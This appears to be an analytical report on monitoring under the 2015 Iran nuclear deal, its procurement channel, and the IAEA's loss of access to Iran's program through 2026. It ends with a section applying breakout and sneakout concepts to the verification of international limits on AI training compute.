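A conversion plant turns uranium concentrate into gas for the centrifuges. The deal had no separate measure for finding a secret conversion plant. It relied on keeping uranium away from such a plant and on intelligence agencies or inspectors noticing it.

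The IAEA focused its centrifuge monitoring on two parts that are hard to make, rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin) and bellows (thin, flexible joints between sections of a tube). Iran had to give inspectors a list of all its tubes and bellows, including those already in centrifuges. It also had to declare the machines that form tubes from metal or wind them from carbon fiber, and let inspectors monitor those machines continuously.

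The deal also left Iran little lawful reason to make centrifuges. Iran had to replace broken IR-1s from the thousands in storage, and for the first ten years it could make new ones only if that stock fell to 500. So a workshop making IR-1 rotors in 2017 would have been breaking the deal, regardless of their stated purpose.

These protections were due to end one at a time. The import controls would expire in October 2025. Monitoring would end in 2031 for stored centrifuges, 2036 for rotor tubes and bellows, and 2041 for ore concentrate, counting from January 2016, when the nuclear limits took effect. After year ten, Iran could also make up to 200 complete IR-6 centrifuges and 200 IR-8s a year. The IAEA would still be counting rotors then, but it would have to distinguish illegal production from legal production.

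### Adding up the chances of detection

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose a secret program has to go through five stages: obtaining ore, converting it, making centrifuge parts, importing equipment and running the plant. If outsiders have an independent 30% chance of detecting it at each stage, the chance that they miss it at all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that they detect it is about 83%.

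Nobody knows the real percentages, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chance of detection at each stage is 10%, the total chance is 41%; if it is 50%, the total is 97%. Detection here also means only that outsiders notice something. In Syria, that happened years before they identified the reactor.

The weakest assumption is that these checks are independent, because one political decision by Iran weakened several of them together. The same inspectorate monitored the ore, the rotors and the stored centrifuges, and it could work only as long as Iran let it. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring measures, and it later had the IAEA's surveillance equipment removed, according to a report to the UN Security Council (2022).

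Good security could have a similar effect, because an organization that keeps its ore secret will probably keep its purchases secret too. Suppose Iran's security is equally likely to be good, with a 10% chance of detection at each stage, or poor, with a 50% chance. The average chance at each stage is still 30%, but the overall chance of detection across five stages falls from 83% to 69%. If a single cause, such as whether Iran has a spy inside the IAEA, decides the outcome at every stage, the overall chance is 30%, the same as for one stage.

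Old stocks let a cheat skip stages. If Iran had hidden enough ore concentrate and rotors before 2015, it would face only three of the five stages, and the chance of detection would be 66%. If it had also stockpiled the foreign equipment it needed, it would face only two, and the chance would be 51%. Monitoring new production does little to reveal old stocks, and the IAEA's inventory of rotors began with a list that Iran supplied.

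Nephew thought a ready-made secret program unlikely, since Iran had reportedly been short of materials even for its declared one. He added that nobody could ever disprove the idea, so it could not help anyone decide whether to accept the deal. This is a fair answer to the claim that Iran might already have a complete plant, but it is less convincing about a few hundred undeclared rotors, which would be much easier to hide and would still shorten the work of building one.

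A hybrid program would also skip the ore and conversion stages, but inspectors might notice the missing gas. Buying finished bomb material would avoid nearly every stage. The deal prohibited such a purchase but provided no special way to detect one.

### How the procurement channel worked

Iran's nuclear program had long relied on front companies and smuggled equipment. The deal created a procurement channel through which Iran could lawfully buy nuclear and dual-use goods with the Security Council's approval.

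The channel used two lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries that coordinate their controls. One covers nuclear material and equipment made for nuclear use, and the other covers dual-use goods such as certain machine tools. Sales of listed equipment needed approval even if the buyer was a non-nuclear business such as a carmaker. A government also had to seek approval for any unlisted item that it judged could contribute to work that broke the deal. The rules also covered related training, finance and brokering, and Iranian investment in uranium mines abroad.

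The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The exporting company asks its own government, which sends a proposal to the Security Council. Companies cannot apply directly. The proposal names the buyer, the use and the place of use, and includes a certificate signed by Iran's atomic energy organization or, for other industries, its trade ministry.
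2. The EU official who coordinates the channel passes the proposal to the Procurement Working Group, made up of Iran and the six powers. The IAEA receives a copy if the goods are for the nuclear program.
3. The members have 20 working days to respond, or 30 if one of them asks for more time. A single objection blocks the sale, unless two members ask the full Joint Commission to reconsider and it approves the sale by consensus within ten working days.
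4. The Security Council has five working days to reject the group's recommendation. If it does nothing, the recommendation stands.

At a June 2017 event, a UN official said that reviews had taken 42 to 58 calendar days, averaging 47 (*The JCPOA Procurement Channel*, 2017, from VCDNP, a research center in Vienna).

Each power in the working group could block a purchase. The United States lost its place in the group when it left the deal in 2018. After that, it could stop a recommended purchase only by persuading the Security Council to pass a resolution within five working days, and Russia or China could veto the resolution.

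After delivery, the IAEA could visit the places where Iran was using nuclear-list goods. For dual-use goods, the exporting government had to secure the right to check their use and location, and had to agree with Iran on how to do so. The Joint Commission could send experts to help.

Governments did not need approval to supply equipment and fuel for light-water reactors such as Bushehr. They also did not need it to help convert the Fordow plant, modernize the Arak reactor or exchange Iran's surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium, but they had to give ten days' notice.

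The channel was to last until October 18, 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect. If the IAEA concluded before then that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, governments would only need to give notice of sales. The channel would close early if the old UN sanctions returned.

### Proposals and unapproved shipments

By December 7, 2020, governments had made 51 proposals, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020). They made six in the first year, 18 in 2017, 18 in 2018 and nine in the next two years.

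| Period | Received | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2017 | 24 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| January–June 2018 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| July 2018–December 2020 | 14 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 51 | 35 | 5 | 10 |

The outcomes for July 2018 onward include three proposals left over from the previous period, and one proposal was still under review at the end. The count of three early refusals comes from the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*. Lincy and Mostatabi (2018), in *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel*, count only two, but their figures do not account for one of the 37 proposals made by then.

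*Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker 2016, updated 2017) describes the first 16 proposals, most of which were for ordinary industry. About two-thirds came from Germany, and the goods included machine tools, carbon fiber, capacitors and frequency changers. Six proposals were for Iranian carmakers and only one was for the nuclear industry, although car factories and oil companies had served as fronts for secret programs before.

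The number of refusals understates how much the channel prevented. Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium, enough feed for about 170 bombs. The six powers advised Kazakhstan not to submit a proposal, because they would not approve one, so the case never appeared in the statistics.

Some goods moved outside the channel. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments bound for Iran between May 2016 and December 2017. They contained 40 tungsten segments, ten capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, an instrument that can measure isotopes. The United States reported that carbon fiber and aluminum alloys had reached Iran without approval. Both can be used in centrifuge rotors if they meet the right specifications.

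The Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don't Forget Procurement* explains that eight months later the UN had confirmed little of this. The countries that made the tungsten and capacitors said these fell below the controlled specifications. The country that made the spectrometer said the device needed approval, but was still reviewing the case. The UN had no further information on the titanium rod and had reached no conclusion on the carbon fiber or the 50 tons of aluminum.

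These reports show that Iranian buyers were still using unofficial routes for sensitive goods. But they are weak evidence of a secret enrichment plant, because tungsten and titanium are also used in missiles, and German intelligence found that Iran was still seeking missile technology through front companies.

### Why a purchase outside the channel mattered

Carbon fiber can be used in aircraft, missiles or centrifuges. If purchases did not need approval, a government that discovered a secret shipment would have to prove what Iran wanted it for, and Iran could nearly always suggest a harmless use. The 2015 deal allowed Iran and the six powers to take part in transfers of listed goods only after approval through a procurement channel. Iran would break that rule by accepting an unapproved shipment, even if the goods were meant for a car factory.

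Asking a supplier for goods did not in itself violate this rule, and Albright and Stricker feared that Iran could make requests in many countries until it found a careless one. Unlisted goods needed approval only if the exporting government judged them risky, so Iran could buy materials just below the controlled specifications without breaking the rule, as it may have tried to do with the tungsten.

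A lawful channel also makes illegal purchases easier to recognize. If honest buyers use it, there are fewer innocent transactions outside it that intelligence agencies could mistake for illegal ones. Nephew thought this would help analysts judge what Iran intended and decide which leads to pursue.

This benefit depends on how many honest buyers use the channel. Suppose Iranian firms make 100 purchases of listed goods a year for ordinary industry and two for a secret plant. If nobody uses the channel, a purchase that an agency discovers at random has a 2% chance of being for the plant. If 90 of the ordinary purchases go through the channel, only 12 purchases remain outside it, including the two for the plant, and the chance rises to 17%. If only 20 go through, the chance is still just over 2%.

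Light use of the channel therefore made it less useful as a source of leads. An unapproved purchase was still illegal, but in practice it might go unpunished. Iran could call the purchase a mistake or blame a private company, and nothing in the deal required it to return the goods. As with other small violations, governments would hesitate to bring back UN sanctions over something as minor as a box of capacitors.

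### Criticisms and replies

The rules made exporting governments responsible for applying for approval because Iran had insisted on this during the negotiations. In June 2018, after the reports of unapproved shipments, Iran's ambassador urged the UN to teach governments their obligations. The Washington Institute called this brazen, since Iran could have refused any goods that arrived without approval. The UN and the European Union put much of their effort into explaining the channel, which could help with exporters who did not know the rules but not with those deliberately avoiding them.

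The UN also depended on governments to report on themselves. When someone alleged an illegal sale, the country that had made the item told the Security Council whether the item met the controlled specifications, and nobody checked the answer. The findings on the tungsten and capacitors rest entirely on such statements. A panel of UN experts had investigated violations under the earlier sanctions, but the new system had no such panel. Lincy and Mostatabi wanted UN experts to examine seized goods themselves, as they already did with Iranian missiles and weapons.

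Checks inside Iran were another weak point. By mid-2017 there were no reports that any exporting government had checked how a buyer was using its goods. Albright and Stricker doubted that China, for example, would check diligently, and wanted every member of the working group to have the right to check.

They also thought the reviews were too short. Officials told them that each agency typically had one to five days to investigate a buyer. Any of the six powers could object and let the exporter apply again later, and Albright and Stricker recommended that Western governments do this whenever they ran out of time.

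The exemptions for Fordow and Arak are harder to defend. Russia and China, which were to do the work there, had both pressed for them. Other governments would learn of the transfers but could not block them, even though Russian help with centrifuges for medical or industrial isotopes might also teach Iran something about enriching uranium.

China's absence from the procurement channel raised the most suspicion. In March 2018, Albright and Stricker reported in *Iran Nuclear Deal Procurement Channel Update* that no proposals had come from China, although it had long been a route for illegal supplies to Iran. They feared that Chinese companies were still selling dual-use goods without approval, but did not claim to have proved a violation.

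### What the low traffic shows

Many officials had expected a large number of proposals. Behzad Saberi, an Iranian member of the working group, acknowledged at the 2017 event that there had been fewer than expected. He said that companies and banks needed time to learn a new system, that some feared dealing with Iran at all, and that Iranian factories had learned under sanctions to make their own parts or do without.

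Saberi had an interest in a harmless explanation, but several of these points are plausible. The Washington Institute also found that banks were reluctant to finance sales to Iran, and that some exporters may not have known about the channel. But it also suggested that Iranian companies kept their smuggling networks because they could not count on foreign banks and suppliers, and that the smuggling in turn scared those banks and suppliers away.

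The fall in proposals after mid-2018, from 13 in one half-year to five in the next, is consistent with the return of US sanctions, which exposed many of the channel's transactions to American penalties. However, the numbers are too small to establish the cause.

The channel handled much less trade than its designers had planned for. The low traffic is not enough to estimate how much trade bypassed the channel, because nobody published the total quantity of controlled goods that Iran was importing. Fifty-one proposals might have been most of that trade or a small fraction of it. The figure is consistent with Iran having stopped buying, buying innocently from uninformed exporters, or equipping a secret plant.

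The channel was still open in its last year. A report attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) records that the working group had met five times since early December, bringing its total to 99, but had no proposals to review.

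## Iran's declared and hidden capacity since 2018

By May 2025, the procurement group had nothing left to review, and little else of the 2015 deal was working. Iran kept to the nuclear limits until about a year after the United States withdrew in May 2018. It openly expanded its declared enrichment program from 2019 and cut back what inspectors could see from 2021. By late 2026, the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, what had happened to its uranium enriched to 60%, or where it had put its newest enrichment plant.

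### Growth at the declared plants

| Period | Enrichment program | Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2016–May 2018 | Within the deal's limits | Full monitoring under the deal |
| From mid-2019 | Over the limits on stock and enrichment level | Full monitoring continues |
| From early 2021 | 20% uranium from January, 60% from April | No Additional Protocol visits or access to centrifuge workshops from February |
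| From June 2022 | Stock of 60% uranium grows | Iran has the deal's cameras removed; visits to enrichment plants continue |
| Late 2024 | Breakout time two weeks or less | As before |
| From June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb the main plants | No access to any bombed site |
| From March 2026 | Unknown | Bushehr power plant only |

IAEA inspectors kept visiting Natanz and Fordow until June 2025, so other governments could follow the expansion of those plants as it happened. DW oversimplifies when it writes that Iran halted cooperation with the agency after the American withdrawal.

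Iran's breakout time fell from about a year under the nuclear deal to 3.8 months in February 2020 (Albright and Burkhard's central estimate) and to two weeks or less by late 2024.

Most of the later drop in breakout time came from Iran's enriched uranium rather than its centrifuges. Its stock of 60% uranium would yield about 250 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for ten bombs. Goldston puts the work needed to enrich the whole stock at 564 separative work units (SWU), or about 56 per bomb. Even the 5,060 old IR-1 centrifuges that the deal allowed could do the work for one bomb in under five days, though technicians would need extra time to rearrange the cascades.

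As far as anyone outside Iran knows, its leaders never ordered the dash.

### How a declared program became a possible hidden one

Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored material and equipment are. They cannot fully rebuild this record after a gap. The records for Iran's centrifuges and its uranium now both have gaps, but the centrifuge gap is older and harder to repair.

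In February 2021 Iran shut inspectors out of the workshops where it makes, assembles and tests centrifuges. Cameras installed under the nuclear deal kept recording, but Iran held on to the recordings, and in June 2022 it had the cameras removed. Five years after inspectors lost access, the IAEA could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it was still making them, according to the agency's June report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

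Suppose inspectors counted 10,000 rotors before the gap and 15,000 after it, and Iran says it made 5,000 in between. The inspectors can confirm that the 15,000 exist, but Iran might have made 5,500 and put 500 somewhere else. Factory records and purchases of raw materials could narrow the uncertainty but not remove it, because Iran would be supplying most of the records.

The gap in inspectors' knowledge of Iran's uranium began when Israel attacked on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had last recorded the location of the uranium enriched to 60% three days earlier, according to Euronews (2026). The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the attack began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Iran also had about 184 kg enriched up to 20% and about 6,000 kg enriched up to 5%.

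The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium on one day in June 2025, but news reports still use it as if it were current. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), for instance, gives it as the stockpile that Iran "maintains". The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months.

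If inspectors returned, uranium would be easier to account for than centrifuges, because inspectors know how much there should be. If Iran showed them about 440 kg, they could rule out any large diversion. If it showed them 390 kg, they would be much less sure, because Iran could say that the bombing had crushed or buried the other 50 kg, which would be enough for a bomb.

### How much smaller a secret plant could be

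A secret plant starting from uranium enriched to 60% would need only a small fraction of the centrifuges required to start from natural uranium. The table shows how many centrifuges would be needed to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year, assuming 0.9 SWU per IR-1 and Heinonen's figure of 5 SWU per IR-2m.

| Starting material | Work for one bomb | IR-1s needed | IR-2ms needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
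| Natural uranium | 4,800 SWU | 5,300 | 960 |
| 3.67% uranium | 1,300 SWU | 1,400 | 260 |
| 60% uranium | 56 SWU | 62 | 11 |

The estimates assume waste containing 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% U-235 respectively. Eleven machines are probably too few to connect into a working cascade, so the bottom row is a lower bound on the number needed.

A more realistic plant might have 200 IR-2ms. Ignoring startup time, it could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about three weeks and the entire 60% stock in seven months. Based on Iran Watch's figure for the floor space at Fordow, the machines would fit in about 2,100 square feet, smaller than a tennis court.

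Such a plant would also need no secret ore or conversion plant, because the uranium is already a gas. If Iran had kept back some centrifuges and equipment, it would have to hide only the running of the plant, the last of the five stages in the earlier example. With the same invented 30% chance of detection at each stage, the overall chance of detection would drop from 83% to 30%.

Iran might not need to enrich the uranium further. The Arms Control Association's *Pragmatic Nuclear Priorities for Renewed U.S.-Iran Talks* notes that uranium enriched to 60% can technically be used in a bomb. The device would need more uranium and be heavier, so a missile might not be able to carry it.

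The main obstacle is getting at the uranium unnoticed. Before the June 2025 war, Iran stored uranium gas enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in March 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought a significant amount of the most enriched material was there. Satellites monitor the entrances, and DW quotes Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organization, as complaining of daily warnings that "if you touch anything, you'll be attacked". The danger is therefore greatest if Iran moved some of the uranium out of the tunnels before the war, or if the secret plant is inside them.

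### The Isfahan enrichment plant

Iran declared the Isfahan plant on June 12, 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The agency asked to examine the plant's design and check the building against it immediately, and Iran agreed. Inspectors were due to visit on June 13, but Israel attacked Iran that day and the agency cancelled the visit.

On February 6, 2026, the IAEA asked Iran to reschedule. Iran replied the same day that both the plant and the tunnel complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", without saying where the plant was or whether it had contained nuclear material. Twelve days later, the agency offered to start with the drawings, at an office in Tehran if Iran preferred. By November, Iran had still not shown the agency the drawings.

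The IAEA wrote in its report of November 13, 2026, seen by Reuters, that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. That would fit Iran's statement that attackers hit it, since the tunnels were a target in June 2025. But a senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's location was still unknown.

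The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) cites a passage in the November report about regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance and presumes the IAEA fears that Iran is moving enriched uranium toward the new plant. This is possible, but the IAEA had described the traffic in the same words in February, so the passage may not refer to anything new. Satellite images also cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

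Iran declared the plant, and there is no public evidence that it has enriched any uranium there, so the plant is so far neither a breakout nor a sneakout. But inspectors have no cameras in the plant and no samples or drawings from it. If Iran started enriching there, they might take as long to find out as they would at an undeclared plant.

Iran's declaration of the Isfahan plant was still useful because it made the plant's existence public, and each refusal to let inspectors in is a documented breach of Iran's obligations. At Fordow, by contrast, intelligence agencies spent years establishing what a tunnel was for.

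Iran may also have broken the rules by declaring the plant late. Under the modified Code 3.1, which the IAEA considers binding, Iran had to declare the plant when it decided to build it. Under the old 180-day rule, the only one Iran accepts, Iran could still have declared an empty plant on time in June 2025. If the plant already contained uranium, Iran had probably broken both rules.

The plant would become part of a sneakout if Iran secretly took 60% enriched uranium there and enriched it further. In 2015 the main protection against such a hybrid was that inspectors would notice uranium missing from the declared stock, which they cannot do while they have no access to it.

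### UN sanctions and the first return of inspectors

Inspectors left Iran at the end of June 2025 and began to return in late August, starting with the power plant at Bushehr. On September 9, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones.

The six UN resolutions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force on September 28. They require Iran to stop all enrichment, any work on extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and its heavy-water projects. Iran calls their return null and void. Under the deal's terms, their return also closed the procurement channel, three weeks before the channel was due to expire.

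On November 20 the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. Iran still allowed some inspections. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited none of the bombed facilities but 12 of the 13 that had escaped damage; the other was a power plant in early construction. The Associated Press's statement that Bushehr is the only facility inspected since June 2025 is therefore wrong for the first eight months, though it is right for the period since the next war began.

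### The 2026 war and the June memorandum

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Satellite images later showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attack came, and inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, on June 1–3 and September 12–15.

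In mid-June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum, which Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes as broad agreements in principle to end the war. They disagreed about inspections almost immediately. On June 24 Grossi signaled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said this would happen only after a final deal (Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)). Two days later Grossi maintained that the memorandum granted access, although Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to allow it (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). Inspectors have not reached any of the bombed sites since then.

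Fighting resumed after the memorandum, although the Arms Control Association writes that the memorandum ended the war. In early September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. In November Reuters still described the two countries as at war.

### The September referral to the Security Council

On September 9 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), 23 of the 35 members voted in favor, Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight abstained, and one could not vote because it was behind on its dues.

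The formal ground for the referral was Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the board had ruled a breach in June 2025. The IAEA's statute requires a referral after such a finding. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said the board had waited more than a year to give Iran a chance to cooperate. They also complained that Iran had not even told the IAEA where the Isfahan plant was.

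The referral is unlikely to have much effect. As the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out, Russia and China can veto any action by the council, and both condemned the resolution. UN sanctions were also already back in force, so Iran was already under most of the penalty the board was threatening.

### Why Iran says it will not let inspectors in

Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. Iran argued, in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that the United States, as a board member, would learn what inspectors found and might use the findings to choose targets.

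This does not excuse Iran legally, because its safeguards agreement has no exception for threats. Grossi told Iran in February that its cooperation could not depend on the threats being removed. The four Western governments also say that no technical obstacle is keeping inspectors out.

The practical worry is still hard to dismiss, because Israel and the United States bombed the plants that Iran had declared and opened to inspectors. The Isfahan plant's location could be very useful to anyone planning another attack. Iran would probably have less reason to hide the plant if it expected the plant to survive more than a few weeks after an inspection. But Iran would keep the location secret whether it feared an attack or wanted to hide enrichment, so its silence is poor evidence of its motive.

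At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi repeated his demand for immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which makes the inspections depend on talks with the United States.

### The talks as of December 2026

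Those talks have gone badly. In late September Donald Trump rejected an Iranian proposal but wanted to keep talking, according to Geo News' *US, Iran return to indirect diplomacy as Trump rejects proposal* (2026). At the end of October ANI (2026) reported a draft framework that included moving Iran's highly enriched uranium to another country. Moving it would remove the most dangerous feed for a secret plant, provided inspectors could first establish how much was left.

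By then Vice President JD Vance had written to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct talks. Araghchi called the letter positive but saw no need to meet yet. On November 12 Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on crime and corruption in American cities. A week later Reuters described the talks as deadlocked and reported growing speculation about new strikes. The Arms Control Association wrote in its December issue that Trump was unlikely to escalate, because both Republicans and Democrats would probably push back.

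### Who was right in 2015?

Albright's forecast has held up best of those made in 2014 and 2015. He expected Iran to expand its declared program first and choose a route to the bomb later, and from 2019 to 2025 Iran more or less carried out that expansion. Those who wanted strict limits on declared plants were also right that the limits mattered, because breakout time fell from about a year to two weeks after Iran abandoned them.

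Iran spent at least six months within two weeks of producing a bomb's worth of uranium, but apparently did not attempt a breakout. Acton would explain this by saying that inspectors were still watching, so a dash would have been too risky. Narang classes Iran as a hedger, which would mean that it wanted the option of a bomb more than the bomb itself. Iran's behavior fits both explanations.

Acton predicted that Iran would most likely use a secret plant. As far as is publicly known, nobody has exposed a working one since Fordow. Iran may not have built one, or it may have built one that nobody noticed. Since February 2021, when inspectors lost the right to visit undeclared sites, the lack of a discovery has been weaker evidence that no such plant exists.

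By late 2026, the more pressing danger is that Iran could build a bomb in secret. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged its three known operating enrichment plants, so Iran can no longer use them to make weapons-grade uranium quickly. It also ended the inspections that tracked Iran's uranium enriched to 60%.

This hidden danger grew largely out of the declared program. Iran made its 60% uranium openly, at inspected plants, and that uranium would now let a secret plant be so small. Negotiators had treated limits at Natanz and the search for secret plants as separate problems when they debated where to use their leverage, but strict limits on the declared stock would have protected against both dangers. This criticism applies less to Acton's proposed compromise than it may seem, because he offered to accept more centrifuges, not a larger or more enriched stock.

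Critics who warned that Iran could withdraw its transparency were also right. Iran ended access under the Additional Protocol with a single decision, but took more than four years to accumulate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It also reversed the physical limits, but more slowly, and other governments could see it happening.

None of this shows whether the deal would have worked. All its parties carried it out for only 28 months, from January 2016 to May 2018, and Iran complied throughout. The expansion after 2019 doesn't count as the cheating critics predicted, because the United States had already left and reimposed sanctions. But supporters cannot assume that Iran would have kept complying, especially after January 2026, when the deal would have begun to let it replace its old centrifuges with better ones. The caps of 300 kg and 3.67% would have lasted until January 2031. If Iran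 had kept to them, its entire legal stock today would contain too little U-235 for one bomb.

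## Breakout and sneakout under an AI agreement

From the first day of an agreement to limit AI training, a government with large data centers could be as close to a violation as Iran was to a bomb's worth of uranium in late 2024. The chips that serve its companies' customers could also carry out a forbidden training run.

### Three ways to break a limit on training

Suppose several governments ban training runs above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP) and declare their large data centers to inspectors. One of them could renounce the ban, or openly ignore it, and start a forbidden run in a declared data center, which is breakout. It could instead do the run in a declared data center while telling inspectors that the chips were doing permitted work. Or it could train the model on chips it had never declared, which is sneakout.

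Secretly misusing a declared data center is like diverting uranium from a declared plant, but it leaves less evidence. Diverted uranium leaves a gap in the accounts that inspectors may find months later. A secret training run uses chip time but leaves every chip in its rack, and inspectors can't measure the time used unless something recorded it during the run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into two tasks. The first is to check that each declared use of computing power is reported truthfully and is allowed. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, whether on declared chips or hidden ones. Secret misuse of a declared data center can come under either task. It comes under the first if the developer reports a forbidden run as customer service, and under the second if the developer leaves the run out of the records.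 Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, use a simpler division between unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers.

Neither scheme is very relevant to open breakout, because a government that renounces the agreement has no need to hide what it is doing. The important factor then is how long other governments have to respond.

### How long a forbidden run takes

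For a training run, the breakout formula is:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed achieved in practice. With a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

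The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty led by the United States and China with these limits:

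- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 FLOP is banned.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who may see the code and data.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility.

The table applies the formula to these limits and to a run 100 times larger than the draft would allow.

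| H100s | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 10^24 FLOP (banned above this) | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The shortest times are theoretical because engineers can't spread a small run efficiently over a huge number of chips. For 16 chips, Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that runs about twice as fast. Their draft counts each operation in that format in full, so a developer using that format would reach the limit sooner but could not do more training.

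The limit is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

A developer could cross the training limit without building a dangerous model, just as enriching uranium to 4% would have broken the 2015 deal without giving Iran a bomb. For uranium, analysts could define breakout time as the time needed to produce 25 kg of weapons-grade material. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training a particularly dangerous model would take, so an estimate of AI breakout time is only as meaningful as the FLOP figure someone chooses as its endpoint.

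### Why an open breakout could be so short

The 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time by removing most of its centrifuges and enriched uranium. An AI agreement that limits only training leaves a government's chips, power and cooling in place. To break out, its engineers may need only to load different software, and they could have written the code and collected the data beforehand.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may leave breakout time too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely instead on monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Their draft would also gather chips into declared facilities, partly because other governments could disable them more easily there.

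Some ways of lengthening breakout time would leave the chips in use. Training needs far more data to flow between chips than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest grouping chips in sets of a size such as 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. A government breaking out would have to rewire the data center before training, much as Iran would have had to rearrange its cascades at Natanz.

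Chips that can only run finished models would be a stronger barrier. Scher and Thiergart think these would take at least two years to develop and might be impossible to secure against a capable government. Another possibility is a lock that lets other governments switch the chips off remotely. If the lock worked, a government would have to defeat it or replace the chips before training anything.

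Existing models could shorten a breakout, as Iran's 60% uranium did, because most of the work is already done. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, which a thousand H100s would reach in about three days.

Breakout time also shrinks if companies keep installing chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that computing power doubles every six months during a pause. At that rate, breakout time would fall from 29 days to about a week in the agreement's first year. For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft lets its governing council cap annual chip production.

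A government could also leave the agreement lawfully. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a party give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest construction of a large AI data center so far took around four months. The notice period is meant to let a party resume training before a country outside the agreement can build a data center and overtake it. Four months is much more warning than 29 days, but only a government willing to follow the exit procedure would give it.

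### Is a secret run still the greater danger?

Acton ranked sneakout above breakout in 2014 partly because inspectors would notice a breakout and other governments might then have time to stop it. Under an AI agreement with a breakout time of 29 days, inspectors would notice immediately, but governments would have little time to act. By Levi's estimates for Iran, 29 days is long enough for air strikes but far too short for economic pressure. Air strikes are also a much less credible threat against the United States or China than against Iran.

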